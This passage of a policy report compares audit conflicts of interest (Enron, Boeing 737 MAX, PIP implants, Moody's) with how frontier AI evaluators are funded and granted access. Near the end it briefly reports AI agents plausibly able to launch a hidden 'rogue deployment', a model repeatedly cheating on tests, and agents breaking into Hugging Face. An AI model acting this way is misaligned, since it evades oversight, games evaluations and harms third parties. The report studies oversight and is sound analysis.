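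Auditors don't seem to treat large clients more leniently either. Reynolds and Francis found that local accounting offices were stricter with the clients they depended on most, but large companies may differ from small ones in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

### Why accountants might be stricter

Accounting firms have more to lose from a bad report than garages or rating agencies do, so the loss from exposure (L) in the economic models' reporting condition is larger for them. Shareholders can sue an auditor whose client collapses, whereas American rating agencies long defended themselves in court by arguing that a rating is an opinion, which the constitution protects as free speech.

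A bad audit also comes to light sooner than a bad rating. A company that was about to fail when its auditor approved its accounts will usually fail within a year or two. Becker and Milbourn point out that agencies first rate many corporate bonds ten or even twenty years before the bonds mature. The analyst who gave the rating may have retired by then.

Reputation may also matter less to rating agencies because regulation guarantees them some customers. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) summarises this argument by the law professor Frank Partnoy. Regulators have required insurers, banks and money-market funds to hold bonds with good ratings from officially recognised agencies, so issuers need a rating to sell their bonds, whether or not anyone believes it. An AI law that required a certificate from an approved evaluator, without checking whether the evaluator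 was any good, could have the same effect.

Government inspection of auditors can't explain the early results on fees, because the companies in these studies published their accounts before it existed. Congress created the PCAOB, which inspects accounting firms, in 2002. Before that, accounting firms reviewed one another. The law that created the PCAOB also banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, so researchers can't repeat the comparison under the old conditions.

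Inspections don't always stop leniency. New York carried out nearly 7,000 audits of its garages in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Chilean officials visit stations every week without warning, but they mostly check the machines and premises, and only sometimes follow a car through its test. The colleges in Gujarat repeated the auditor's measurements, which makes a false report much easier to catch.

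The research on accounting fees also has a more basic limit. If every auditor softens its reports a little because the client hires it, whatever the size of the fee, comparing clients with high and low fees won't reveal the bias, because it is the same in both groups. The studies can show that an extra dollar of fees makes little difference, but not that auditors would behave the same way if someone else hired them.

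### Moody's gets its own shareholders

Moody's was a division of Dun & Bradstreet, a listed company that sold business information, until October 2000, when it became a separate company with its own shares. *Did going public impair Moody's credit ratings?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2013) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same new bonds before and after the change. S&P belonged to the publisher McGraw-Hill throughout.

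| Period | New bonds | Moody's compared with S&P |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1995–1999 | 5,722 | 0.302 notches stricter |
| 2001–2005 | 2,783 | 0.286 notches more generous |

The shift of 0.588 notches corresponded to an interest rate about 13 basis points lower for the average borrower. S&P's ratings showed no change, so the shift came from Moody's. The shift was larger for companies that issued a lot of bonds and for those that also bought ratings for complex financial products, which were becoming a major business.

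Kedia and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- Moody's might have learned to judge borrowers better, but its higher ratings did not go with fewer defaults.
- Moody's takes into account how much investors recover after a default, but recoveries had not changed.
- Fitch was expanding at the same time, but Moody's also became more generous in industries where competition from Fitch had changed least.

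The researchers still had only one company and one date. They acknowledge that anything else that affected Moody's more than S&P after 2000 could have produced the same shift.

Moody's separation from Dun & Bradstreet let its managers gain more directly from its profits. Shares in the new Moody's gave a manager a stake only in ratings, rather than in Dun & Bradstreet's many businesses. The separation was not a simple move from private to public ownership, since Dun & Bradstreet already had outside shareholders. Former employees told the official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis that Moody's began rewarding compliant analysts with promotions, bonuses and stock options.

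### Ratings for the shareholders' other companies

The listing also gave Moody's two large, stable shareholders. From 2001 to 2010, Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway owned an average of 16.4% and the investment manager Davis Selected Advisors 6.9%. Both owned shares in companies that Moody's rated.

In their 2015 paper, Kedia and colleagues examined 9,550 new bonds from those years. Compared with S&P, Moody's rated bonds from companies that made up at least 0.25% of either shareholder's portfolio for a year 0.467 notches more favourably than other bonds. The researchers estimate that a full notch saved an average borrower about $400,000 a year in interest, so this advantage was worth a little under $190,000 a year.

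Moody's was also slower to downgrade these companies. When both agencies made the same downgrade, Moody's made it 71 days later than S&P on average. The timing of their upgrades did not differ significantly.

Even if Buffett chooses companies that deserve good ratings, that probably doesn't explain the gap, because S&P rated the same bonds and should have noticed the same strengths. Moody's also did not favour the two investors' large holdings before its listing, when they did not yet own shares in it. Its general shift towards more generous ratings after 2000 can't explain the gap either, because the comparison is with other bonds it rated in the same period.

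Kedia and colleagues found no sign that the higher ratings reflected something Moody's had learned about these companies through its shareholders, since the ratings did not go with a lower expected risk of default. The advantage also grew with the size of the investor's stake in the borrower and with how long the investor had held it. The published version, *Large shareholders and credit ratings* (2017), reports that Moody's rated these companies more generously than Fitch as well as S&P.

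The evidence doesn't show that either investor asked for anything. In the first draft of their paper on Moody's listing (2012), Kedia and colleagues describe Berkshire as a hands-off owner and note Buffett's testimony that he didn't know how Moody's assigned its ratings. But large investors must publish their holdings, so anyone at Moody's could look up what Berkshire owned. A borrower also had good reason to mention its famous shareholder when it asked Moody's for a rating.

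During the three quarters of a year when Goldman Sachs was a large, stable shareholder of S&P's parent, McGraw-Hill, S&P also gave relatively favourable ratings to companies in which Goldman had large holdings. This is very little data, but it suggests that a stake in an auditor's parent company could influence the auditor too.

These two studies examine the closest parallel to an investor owning part of both an AI developer and its evaluator. However, they cover only two agencies and a handful of shareholders, and the same three researchers carried out both.

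### Airlines and accounting firms

Most research on common ownership concerns competitors, not auditors. The best-known study, *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018), found that ticket prices on the average US airline route were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been under separate ownership. Part of the evidence came from the investment manager BlackRock's purchase of a rival in 2009, which changed who owned the airlines for reasons unrelated to air travel.

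Critics object to how they measured common ownership. Their index combines the investors' stakes with each airline's share of passengers on a route, and an airline's prices can affect its share. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022), in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*, concluded that the result came from the market shares, not the ownership stakes.

Common ownership could affect ratings even if it has no effect on air fares, so the dispute over fares matters less for auditors. A fund with 5% of several airlines would have to influence thousands of fares through managers who also answer to other shareholders, while a rating agency can help a major shareholder with a single decision about one bond.

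Accounting firms have traditionally been partnerships, partly to avoid conflicts between clients and outside shareholders. Kedia and colleagues' first draft describes a similar conflict at the Australian law firm Slater and Gordon. When the firm listed its shares in 2007, it warned investors that its lawyers might have to act against shareholders' interests because their duties to courts and clients came first. The draft also gives the opposing argument that a listed firm's owners would want it to stay honest because its share price would reflect its reputation. Moody's ratings became more generous even though it had this incentive.

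Private-equity investors have been buying into American accounting firms since 2021, when TowerBrook invested in EisnerAmper. Grant Thornton's American firm and Baker Tilly made similar deals in 2024. Licensed accountants usually keep ownership of the audit practice, while the investor buys into the tax and consulting business. This separation may protect the audits, but the two businesses often share a name, staff and clients.

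It is too early to tell whether these deals have made audits worse, because a bad audit can take years to discover. The firms that sold stakes may already have been growing faster or short of money, so simply comparing them with other firms would be misleading. Moody's is a useful warning because its managers also came to depend more directly on the profits of one business, but it faced a much lower risk of lawsuits than an accounting firm does.

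### Where payment effects are strong, weak and disputed

The effect seems strongest when customers can take their business elsewhere and nobody who relies on the result is watching closely. Chile's inspection stations became much more lenient when a rival arrived, although their customers had already been paying them. The Gujarat experiment, which stopped factories from switching auditors, is consistent with this.

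The effect of payment on auditors' judgment looks weak when researchers compare larger and smaller fees within a system where every client hires its own auditor. Accounting firms seem able to resist a valuable client on a decision as visible as a going-concern warning, probably because they fear lawsuits and damage to their reputation. The evidence on less visible decisions, such as those about accruals, is disputed.

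The evidence on bond ratings is mixed. S&P's ratings clearly rose when issuers began to pay for them, but economists still disagree about whether the ratings became less accurate and whether Fitch's growth lowered standards.

AI evaluators seem more like credit rating agencies than accounting firms, because outsiders can't easily check many of their decisions and no court has yet held them liable for missing a dangerous flaw.

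## Three audit failures in other industries

Statistics can show that auditors became more lenient, but not what they knew or said to each other. After a disaster, investigators can demand emails, meeting notes and sworn testimony, which may reveal whether an auditor missed a problem or kept quiet about it. Three well-documented failures each involved a different tie between the auditor and the company it checked. Arthur Andersen earned large fees from Enron, Boeing employed the people who checked its aircraft for the government, and a French maker of breast implants paid the German company that certified them.

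### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron, a Texas energy company, was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it declared bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. It had moved debts and losses into partnerships and other separate entities to keep them out of its own accounts. Its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, ran some of these partnerships and made money from them. Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, audited Enron and accepted this accounting.

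Enron paid Andersen about $52m in 2000, $25m for the audit and $27m for other services, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002). Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, told a U.S. House hearing that only $13m of the $27m was for consulting and the rest was for tax work and work related to the audit. But Andersen had charged $5.7m for advice on some of Enron's partnerships, so its auditors were judging arrangements their own firm had helped to design. Most of Enron's directors saw no problem with this and thought it useful to have the auditors involved from the start.

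Andersen put Enron in its "maximum" risk category in both 1999 and 2000. In February 1999 David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron audit, briefed the board's audit committee on accounting practices that Andersen rated as high risk. He wrote in his notes for the meeting that Andersen was "on board" with all of them but that many "push limits". He didn't recommend any change, and no director asked for a second opinion.

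Two years later, 14 senior partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client, and chose to keep it. According to an email summarising the meeting, they discussed Fastow's conflicts of interest, the amounts kept off the balance sheet, and earnings that amounted to "intelligent gambling". They also asked whether the size of the fees alone might make Andersen look dependent, and estimated that the fees could reach $100m a year, the Los Angeles Times (2002) reported.

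The next month, at Enron's request, Andersen removed Carl Bass, a senior partner who had objected to some of Enron's accounting, from his role overseeing the audit. In Acemoglu's model, the threat of dismissal keeps auditors silent only if shareholders don't see a dismissal as a sign of trouble. Enron didn't have to risk alarming shareholders, because it could have one partner replaced and keep Andersen as its auditor. Enron's directors said they hadn't known about the change.

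Andersen failed to find some of the problems in Enron's accounts. Accounting rules let a company leave an entity off its balance sheet if, among other conditions, independent investors supplied at least 3% of the entity's capital. Berardino said Enron hadn't told the auditors about a side arrangement that caused its largest problem entity to fail this test. That entity accounted for 80% of Enron's correction for two such entities. He attributed the other 20% to an honest error of judgement by his own staff. Andersen also withdrew its support for an accounting method it had recommended for a group of entities called the Raptors. That correction cut the value of shareholders' stake in Enron by $1.2bn.

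Andersen's handling of its wider doubts about Enron looks more like a failure to report, although Andersen and the directors disagree about how much it told them. Andersen's lawyers said its briefings were meant to warn the audit committee about high-risk accounting. Robert Jaedicke, the committee's chairman, said the auditors usually expressed comfort and he didn't remember hearing that Enron was pushing limits. Either way, investors got no warning, because Andersen gave Enron's accounts a clean opinion. When a senator asked Jaedicke if he had ever known an auditor to admit being too close to management, he replied that "they would not last very long if they did that".

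Andersen denied that money had affected its judgement. Berardino said the audit fee was similar to what General Electric and Citigroup paid, CFO reported, and he pointed out on television that Enron brought in less than 1% of the revenue of a $10bn firm. The Independent's *Andersen considered dumping Enron a year ago* reported that Andersen called the February 2001 meeting a standard annual review. CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002) described an inquiry by Enron's own board, which concluded that Andersen had not fulfilled its professional responsibilities. In *Andersen Statement, 2 February 2002*, Andrews (2002), an Andersen managing partner, dismissed that inquiry as a self-review that shifted the blame from Enron's bad business decisions.

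Berardino's percentage is a good argument about the firm but a weaker one about the people who did the audit. A $10bn firm would be foolish to risk its reputation for $52m a year. But a partner who spends his career on one enormous client has far more to lose if that client leaves, and he decides what to report. Nobody has proved that Duncan reasoned this way, but it would explain how a firm with so much at stake could still give in to a client.

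Andersen collapsed because of what it did after the audit. As Enron's troubles became public in late 2001, the firm told employees to follow its policy on disposing of documents, and they destroyed a large number of Enron papers. Prosecutors charged Andersen in March 2002 and won a conviction that year. Andersen argued that its staff had only followed the firm's own rules. In *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction. As Seitzinger (2005) explains in *Jury Instructions*, the trial judge hadn't required the jury to find that Andersen knew it was doing wrong or had a particular official proceeding in mind.

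Greenhouse reports in *Justices Reject Auditor Verdict in Enron Scandal* that by then Andersen had lost its clients and shrunk from 28,000 American employees to about 200. The case shows that the risk of ruin doesn't always keep an auditor honest. But the criminal charge was about shredding documents, so the courts never decided whether Enron's fees had made the audit lenient.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

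Some of Boeing's own employees, rather than an outside firm, checked the 737 MAX for the government. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, delegates much of the work to manufacturers under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization. Boeing employees called authorized representatives act for the FAA in checking that a design meets its rules. They know the aircraft well and can examine it every day, but Boeing pays their salaries and controls their careers. This resembles the earlier example of a developer that wholly owns its evaluator.

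The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. False sensor readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Staff of the House Transportation Committee's Democratic majority wrote the final report on the committee's 18-month investigation, according to *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). AirInsight reports that the staff found several cases in which authorized representatives failed to give the FAA important safety information. In some, a representative had raised concerns inside Boeing but not with the FAA.

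A Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, whereas federal guidelines assumed pilots would respond within four. Boeing kept the result from the FAA and the airlines, although the committee conceded that no rule required the company to share it, Business Jet Traveler reported.

Boeing had therefore found some of the danger and failed to report it. The FAA missed this danger partly because it relied on Boeing for information.

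Authorized representatives had reason to be cautious. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* discusses a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible undue pressure in June 2019 and March 2020, according to Claims Journal (2020). Such letters open an inquiry and don't prove that undue pressure occurred, but the survey shows that the problem wasn't limited to one or two engineers.

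The committee found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own experts "at the behest of Boeing", as Axios reported in *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). In one dispute, the experts reported what they considered a flaw in how the design protected the rudder cables from debris if an engine broke apart, but their managers sided with Boeing. DeAngelo's definition of audit quality leaves out this kind of failure because it covers only whether an auditor finds and reports a problem.

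Boeing responded to the committee by promising to change. The FAA welcomed the scrutiny but defended its procedures, which it said "have consistently produced safe aircraft designs", according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. The FAA has a point. Nearly all manufacturers use delegation, as Plane & Pilot noted in *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, and flying became much safer over the decades the FAA relied on it. So delegation alone can't explain why the 737 MAX failed when so many other aircraft didn't.

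Congress kept delegation when it passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, but gave the FAA more control over the people who do the work. The FAA must now approve each new representative at the largest manufacturers and give representatives advisers they can contact directly. Managers who interfere with the representatives' work face civil penalties. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about systems that, like MCAS, can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot.

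These changes make it harder to pressure representatives or hide what they know, but the representatives still work for Boeing. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the Act reported that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced opportunities for retaliation. It thought some remained, particularly in decisions about pay and furloughs.

### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP breast implants

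Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone named in its approved design. Around 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing and certification company, had certified PIP since 1997.

European law required manufacturers of such implants to get approval from a "notified body", an organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. The manufacturer chose and paid this body. TÜV Rheinland had to examine the implant's design documents, approve PIP's quality-control system, and inspect the company periodically to check that it followed that system. The law allowed surprise visits but didn't clearly require them.

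TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It didn't examine PIP's business records or have the implants tested. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that he had ordered his staff to hide the truth from the inspectors. The French medical regulator discovered the unapproved silicone in March 2010, when it inspected the factory after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often. A French court convicted Mas of fraud in 2013.

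TÜV Rheinland argued that it was also a victim of the fraud, and that its job was to assess documents and the quality system rather than test the implants. Different courts reached different conclusions about whether that was enough.

| Date | Court | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2013 | Commercial court, Toulon | TÜV Rheinland is liable to patients and distributors |
| July 2015 | Appeal court, Aix-en-Provence | It met its obligations and isn't liable |
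| February 2017 | Court of Justice of the European Union | It had no general duty to make surprise visits, test implants or examine business records |
| June 2017 | Federal Court of Justice, Germany | A patient's claim for €40,000 fails |
| October 2018 | Court of Cassation, France | The 2015 decision is overturned and the case must be heard again |
| February 2020 | Federal Court of Justice, Germany | Notified bodies can in principle be liable to patients, and a lower court must reconsider another claim |
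| May 2021 | Appeal court, Paris | TÜV Rheinland was negligent |

The 2017 European ruling in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* explains much of the disagreement. The judges held that a notified body must take all necessary steps once it has evidence that a device may break the rules, but they left national law to determine when a patient can claim damages. The outcome therefore depended on whether TÜV Rheinland had seen any warning signs and on what each country's law required of a careful inspector.

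TÜV Rheinland failed to find the fraud, and nobody has shown that it knew about the industrial silicone and concealed it. The fee may have given it a reason to inspect less thoroughly, since PIP could have moved its business to another notified body. But a government-paid inspector who announced every visit and read the same documents would probably have missed the fraud too. Changing who paid would have helped only if it had also led to better inspections.

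The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices addressed the inspections by requiring notified bodies to make surprise visits to manufacturers at least once every five years, though manufacturers still choose and pay these bodies. The backchecks in Gujarat also relied on surprise visits.

### Why scandals can't measure capture

These cases show in detail how ties can weaken oversight, but they can't show how often this happens, because investigators study failed audits and rarely look at successful ones. Almost every listed company pays its auditor, so most failed audits will involve a fee whether or not the fee contributed to the failure.

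In a hypothetical set of 1,000 audits, 10 failed, and in eight of those the auditor also sold the client consulting. If auditors sold consulting in 400 of the 1,000 audits, those audits failed 2% of the time, six times the rate of the others. If they sold it in 800, both groups failed 1% of the time, and consulting made no difference. Investigating only the 10 failures would not distinguish these cases. Researchers also need data on the successful audits, which is why they studied fees and warnings at thousands of companies.

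Hindsight also makes old documents look worse. The notes from Andersen's meeting about Enron seem damning to anyone who knows that the company went bankrupt ten months later. Andersen presumably held similar meetings about other risky clients that survived, and nobody has published those notes. Witnesses and investigators may also have reasons to blame someone else. Enron's directors said Andersen had kept information from them, while Andersen said that Enron had withheld information and that the board's inquiry was protecting the directors.

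But judging by scandals can also make capture look rarer than it is. An auditor may hide a serious flaw that never causes an accident, or a client may quietly fix the flaw before anyone outside notices. If Enron's investments had recovered in 2001, investigators would have had no reason to ask why Andersen removed Carl Bass.

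## Who pays the organisations that evaluate frontier AI

Arthur Andersen, Boeing's representatives and TÜV Rheinland all took payment from the companies they checked. AI evaluators have more varied funding. Some charge developers, some rely on donations or investors' money, and a few are part of governments. Many also get free computing power and access to unreleased models, which may be harder to give up than a fee.

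### Fees, investors and donors

LMArena ranks AI models by asking users which answers they prefer. It also sells evaluations directly to AI developers and other businesses (LMArena, 2026). OpenAI, Google and xAI use its results to improve their models. Most of this work measures how useful a model is rather than how dangerous, but LMArena has the same conflict of interest because its customers include companies whose models it ranks.

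Vals AI, a business that tests models on professional tasks, has grown its revenue eightfold compared with the whole of 2025, according to Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation*. Goodfire has also raised venture capital, including $50m in April 2025. This money lets a startup turn down an awkward client for a while, but investors expect sales to grow, and AI developers are obvious customers for evaluations.

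METR relies on donations. Its listed donors include charities, the UK AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had earlier written in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to such donations if they didn't come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding.

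CNBC (2026) reported that small evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce mostly operate as nonprofits. Apollo Research and Transluce have both had philanthropic support, but developers may also pay them, since nonprofits can charge for evaluations.

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that tests AI models and tracks the industry's growth. It lists every donation of $70,000 or more in *Funders*, including several from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy.

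| Evaluator | Kind of money | Amount | Date | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LMArena | Sales to developers and other businesses | Over $30m a year | December 2025 | LMArena |
| LMArena | Venture capital | $150m | January 2026 | LMArena |
| Vals AI | Venture capital | $40m | August 2026 | CNBC |
| METR | Donations received | $13.6m | 2024 | CNBC |
| METR | Donations committed | About $71m | Six months to August 2026 | CNBC |
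| Epoch AI | Donation from Coefficient Giving | $22.7m | October 2026 | Epoch AI |

The table's two figures for METR measure different things. Donors may spread a commitment over several years, so the tenfold difference between the figures doesn't necessarily mean that METR's yearly income has grown that much.

Governments pay for some evaluation. In 2023 Britain set aside £100m for the taskforce that later became its AI Security Institute. The institute evaluates AI itself and also gives money to METR, an evaluator outside government.

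Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warned that many evaluators are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess, and that an evaluator might rely too heavily on a single client. An evaluator with two equal clients, for example, loses half its income when one leaves. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, an evaluator that specialises in them can't reduce this risk much by taking on more clients.

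### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

Paying for an evaluation can get a developer the test itself, which is more useful to it than a friendly evaluator. In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems for measuring AI models. The next month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Around the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the creation of FrontierMath.

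A dispute followed in January 2025, after it emerged that some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Epoch explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see most of the problems and their solutions, and Epoch was holding some back to check OpenAI's results. OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally.

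Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He thought Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch had told some of them that an AI company was paying, but not which one. It promised to tell future contributors, before they started work, about industry funding and who could see their problems. In March 2025, Epoch also received $70,000 for FrontierMath from Coefficient Giving, which does not develop AI models.

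Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems or that Epoch treated the company leniently. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it reported a score of about 10%, far below OpenAI's figure. Epoch noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power and a different set of problems. Epoch published the lower score even though OpenAI had paid it, which suggests that a fee does not always buy leniency. The more lasting problem was that OpenAI had run the December test itself while holding most of the answers, so outsiders had to trust the score.

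### Anthropic pays Accenture

Anthropic and Accenture are offering by far the largest sums. On 18 September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that evaluators led by Faculty would work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. They will test its models and safeguards and assess whether the models behave as people intend.

Each company expects to invest at least $1bn over five years to build capacity for this work. This figure is for investment, not fees, so it doesn't show what Anthropic will pay Accenture for the evaluations. The minimum averages $200m a year from each company, almost 15 times what METR received in 2024.

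Anthropic said it is paying Accenture directly because of the "importance and urgency of this work", but that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. In a pooled scheme, many companies would pay into a fund and a third party would pay the evaluators. Anthropic proposed this in June, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, and describes direct payment as temporary.

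Urgency is a fair reason for Anthropic to pay now, since nobody has yet set up such a fund, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose a company it already does so much business with. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on its Claude models. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. NPR found that the companies didn't address the potential conflict in their press releases about the evaluation.

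Accenture's size may explain the choice. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and Barnes has said it struggles to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Few organisations could place large teams inside several AI developers, and most that could are consulting or accounting firms with other business in the industry.

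After Enron, the usual worry about auditors was that they sold consulting to the companies they audited. Accenture owns the evaluator Faculty, and it also buys Claude from Anthropic and earns money by helping other businesses use it. If Faculty reported a serious flaw in Claude, some of Accenture's customers might delay buying those services. Suppose Accenture makes $200m a year from this work and a damning report would cut that by a tenth for one year. Accenture would lose $20m, even if Anthropic did not retaliate. Accenture therefore stands to lose money from bad news about Claude, much as a shareholder would, whether or not it owns shares in Anthropic.

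Accenture could reply that it has a much bigger reputation to protect. Its yearly revenue is around $70bn, so even if Anthropic paid it the full $200m a year, that would be about 0.3% of its revenue. Andersen's chief executive made the same argument about Enron. The argument has the same weakness here if the managers running Faculty's Anthropic work depend heavily on that one client. Accenture has one protection that Andersen lacked. Anthropic wants to keep it as a customer and would risk losing its business by punishing it for an honest report.

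On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on what evaluators inside AI companies need to be independent. The Straits Times reported three minimum conditions:

- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should not have other significant commercial business with them.
- It should not accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

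Accenture appears to fail the second condition. It can meet the third while taking Anthropic's money, as long as the amount doesn't depend on what Faculty finds. But the hope of a renewed contract can have the same effect as a payment that depends on the findings.

The social-audit experiment by Pensamiento and Valdés suggested that who chooses the evaluator matters more than who pays it. If so, pooled funding would leave the larger problem in place unless someone other than Anthropic also chose the evaluator.

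Anthropic plans to use several evaluators with different sources of funding, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. METR would use its own money. If Faculty and METR examined the same safety practice and Faculty's reports were consistently milder, readers would have reason to suspect that its ties to Anthropic had influenced them, though the two organisations' different expertise could also explain the gap. Accenture can work for other developers too, which would make it less dependent on Anthropic but give it more clients to please.

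### Access as payment in kind

METR takes no fee from developers, but it acknowledges that it gets "significant free tokens" from them for evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens are small chunks of text, and developers normally charge for computing by the token. In October 2026 Anthropic also gave six METR researchers work laptops, office space and access close to an employee's, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

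Donors could pay for the tokens evaluators use. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $600,000 for computing, and METR could presumably spend some of its donations on computing too. But donors can't buy access to an unreleased model, because only the developer can grant it.

METR relies on this access for most of its assessments. Of the 22 listed on its home page, 19 involved a partnership with the developer. The other three covered models from the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen families, which anyone can download. METR stressed its "unprecedented access" to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI when it described its first Frontier Risk Report to supporters in its *Progress Report* (2026). Donors probably think such access is part of what they are paying for.

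An invented example shows how access can act like a fee. An evaluator raises $20m a year from donors, who would give 10% less if one developer shut it out. Access to that developer is therefore worth $2m a year, the same as the client in the earlier reporting example. With the other numbers unchanged, the expected cost is $9m for reporting a flaw and $5m for hiding it. A self-interested evaluator would stay silent, even though it has never charged the developer anything.

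Staff at a nonprofit don't personally keep the donations, so they may worry less about losing them than an accounting partner worries about losing a client. But they may have better reasons to value access to a developer. Evaluators who believe their presence there helps prevent a disaster can more easily excuse softening a paragraph to keep that access than an accountant can excuse doing so to keep a fee.

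Open Philanthropy noted in a call for research proposals that outside evaluators already faced significant limits on access, and that tighter security would make access harder to get. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR can't be a real check on Anthropic because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has over it.

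But developers also need evaluators. A company that wants governments and customers to believe its safety claims gains little from an evaluator known for flattering its clients, and only a few organisations have a better reputation. Dismissing a well-known evaluator after a harsh report would also look like a cover-up, which weakens the threat of dismissal, as in Acemoglu's model.

METR's recent record gives this argument some support. Its Frontier Risk Report concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" that ran without people's knowledge. METR also found that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on difficult tests, Business Standard reported. Developers continued to work with METR. In August 2026, three months after the risk report, OpenAI brought it in to investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into the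 AI platform Hugging Face, and METR took no payment for the work, according to CNBC. Anthropic's offer of closer access came two months later.

Conditions in both cases favoured honesty. The risk report covered four developers at once, so none of them looked much worse than its competitors. The attack on Hugging Face was already public, and OpenAI badly needed a credible outsider. It is harder to know what happens when an evaluator finds an embarrassing flaw in a single company's model that nobody else has heard about. An evaluator that left out such a finding would have a published record that looked just as good.

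A developer can also punish an evaluator without dropping it, by offering fewer days for the next test, answering questions slowly or giving a rival the more interesting work. Outsiders would struggle to tell such treatment from the effects of the ordinary rush before a release, such as the four business days SecureBio got with OpenAI's Astra.

In the example, suppose a harsh report has a 90% chance of reducing the value of future access by one-fifth. Future access is worth $18m, so the expected cost of reporting is 0.9 × 0.2 × $18m, or about $3.2m. That is less than the $5m expected cost of hiding a serious flaw, so the evaluator reports the flaw. But if the finding is a judgement call with only a 2% chance of becoming public, hiding it has an expected cost of $2m, and the evaluator has reason to tone it down. A developer's need for credible evaluators may therefore do much more to keep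 dramatic findings in reports than to keep in the judgement calls that make up a large part of an evaluator's work.

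## What AI developers let evaluators see and publish

A developer that grants an evaluator access can also choose which models and staff the evaluator sees, how long the work lasts, and which passages to cut from the report before publication. Even an evaluator with no financial ties to the developer can therefore publish a misleading report.

These terms used to be informal. METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had piloted pre-release tests of models with Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, but had no formal arrangements or commitments on access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access" to its internal systems. Over the next two months both companies reached agreements with evaluators, on very different terms.

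### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, to investigate what its agents had done in the Hugging Face attack that summer. The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, an October Reuters report in The Indian Express. They noticed gaps in the transcripts and received a more complete set only on the last visit. If they had kept to the original two days, they would have written their report without it.

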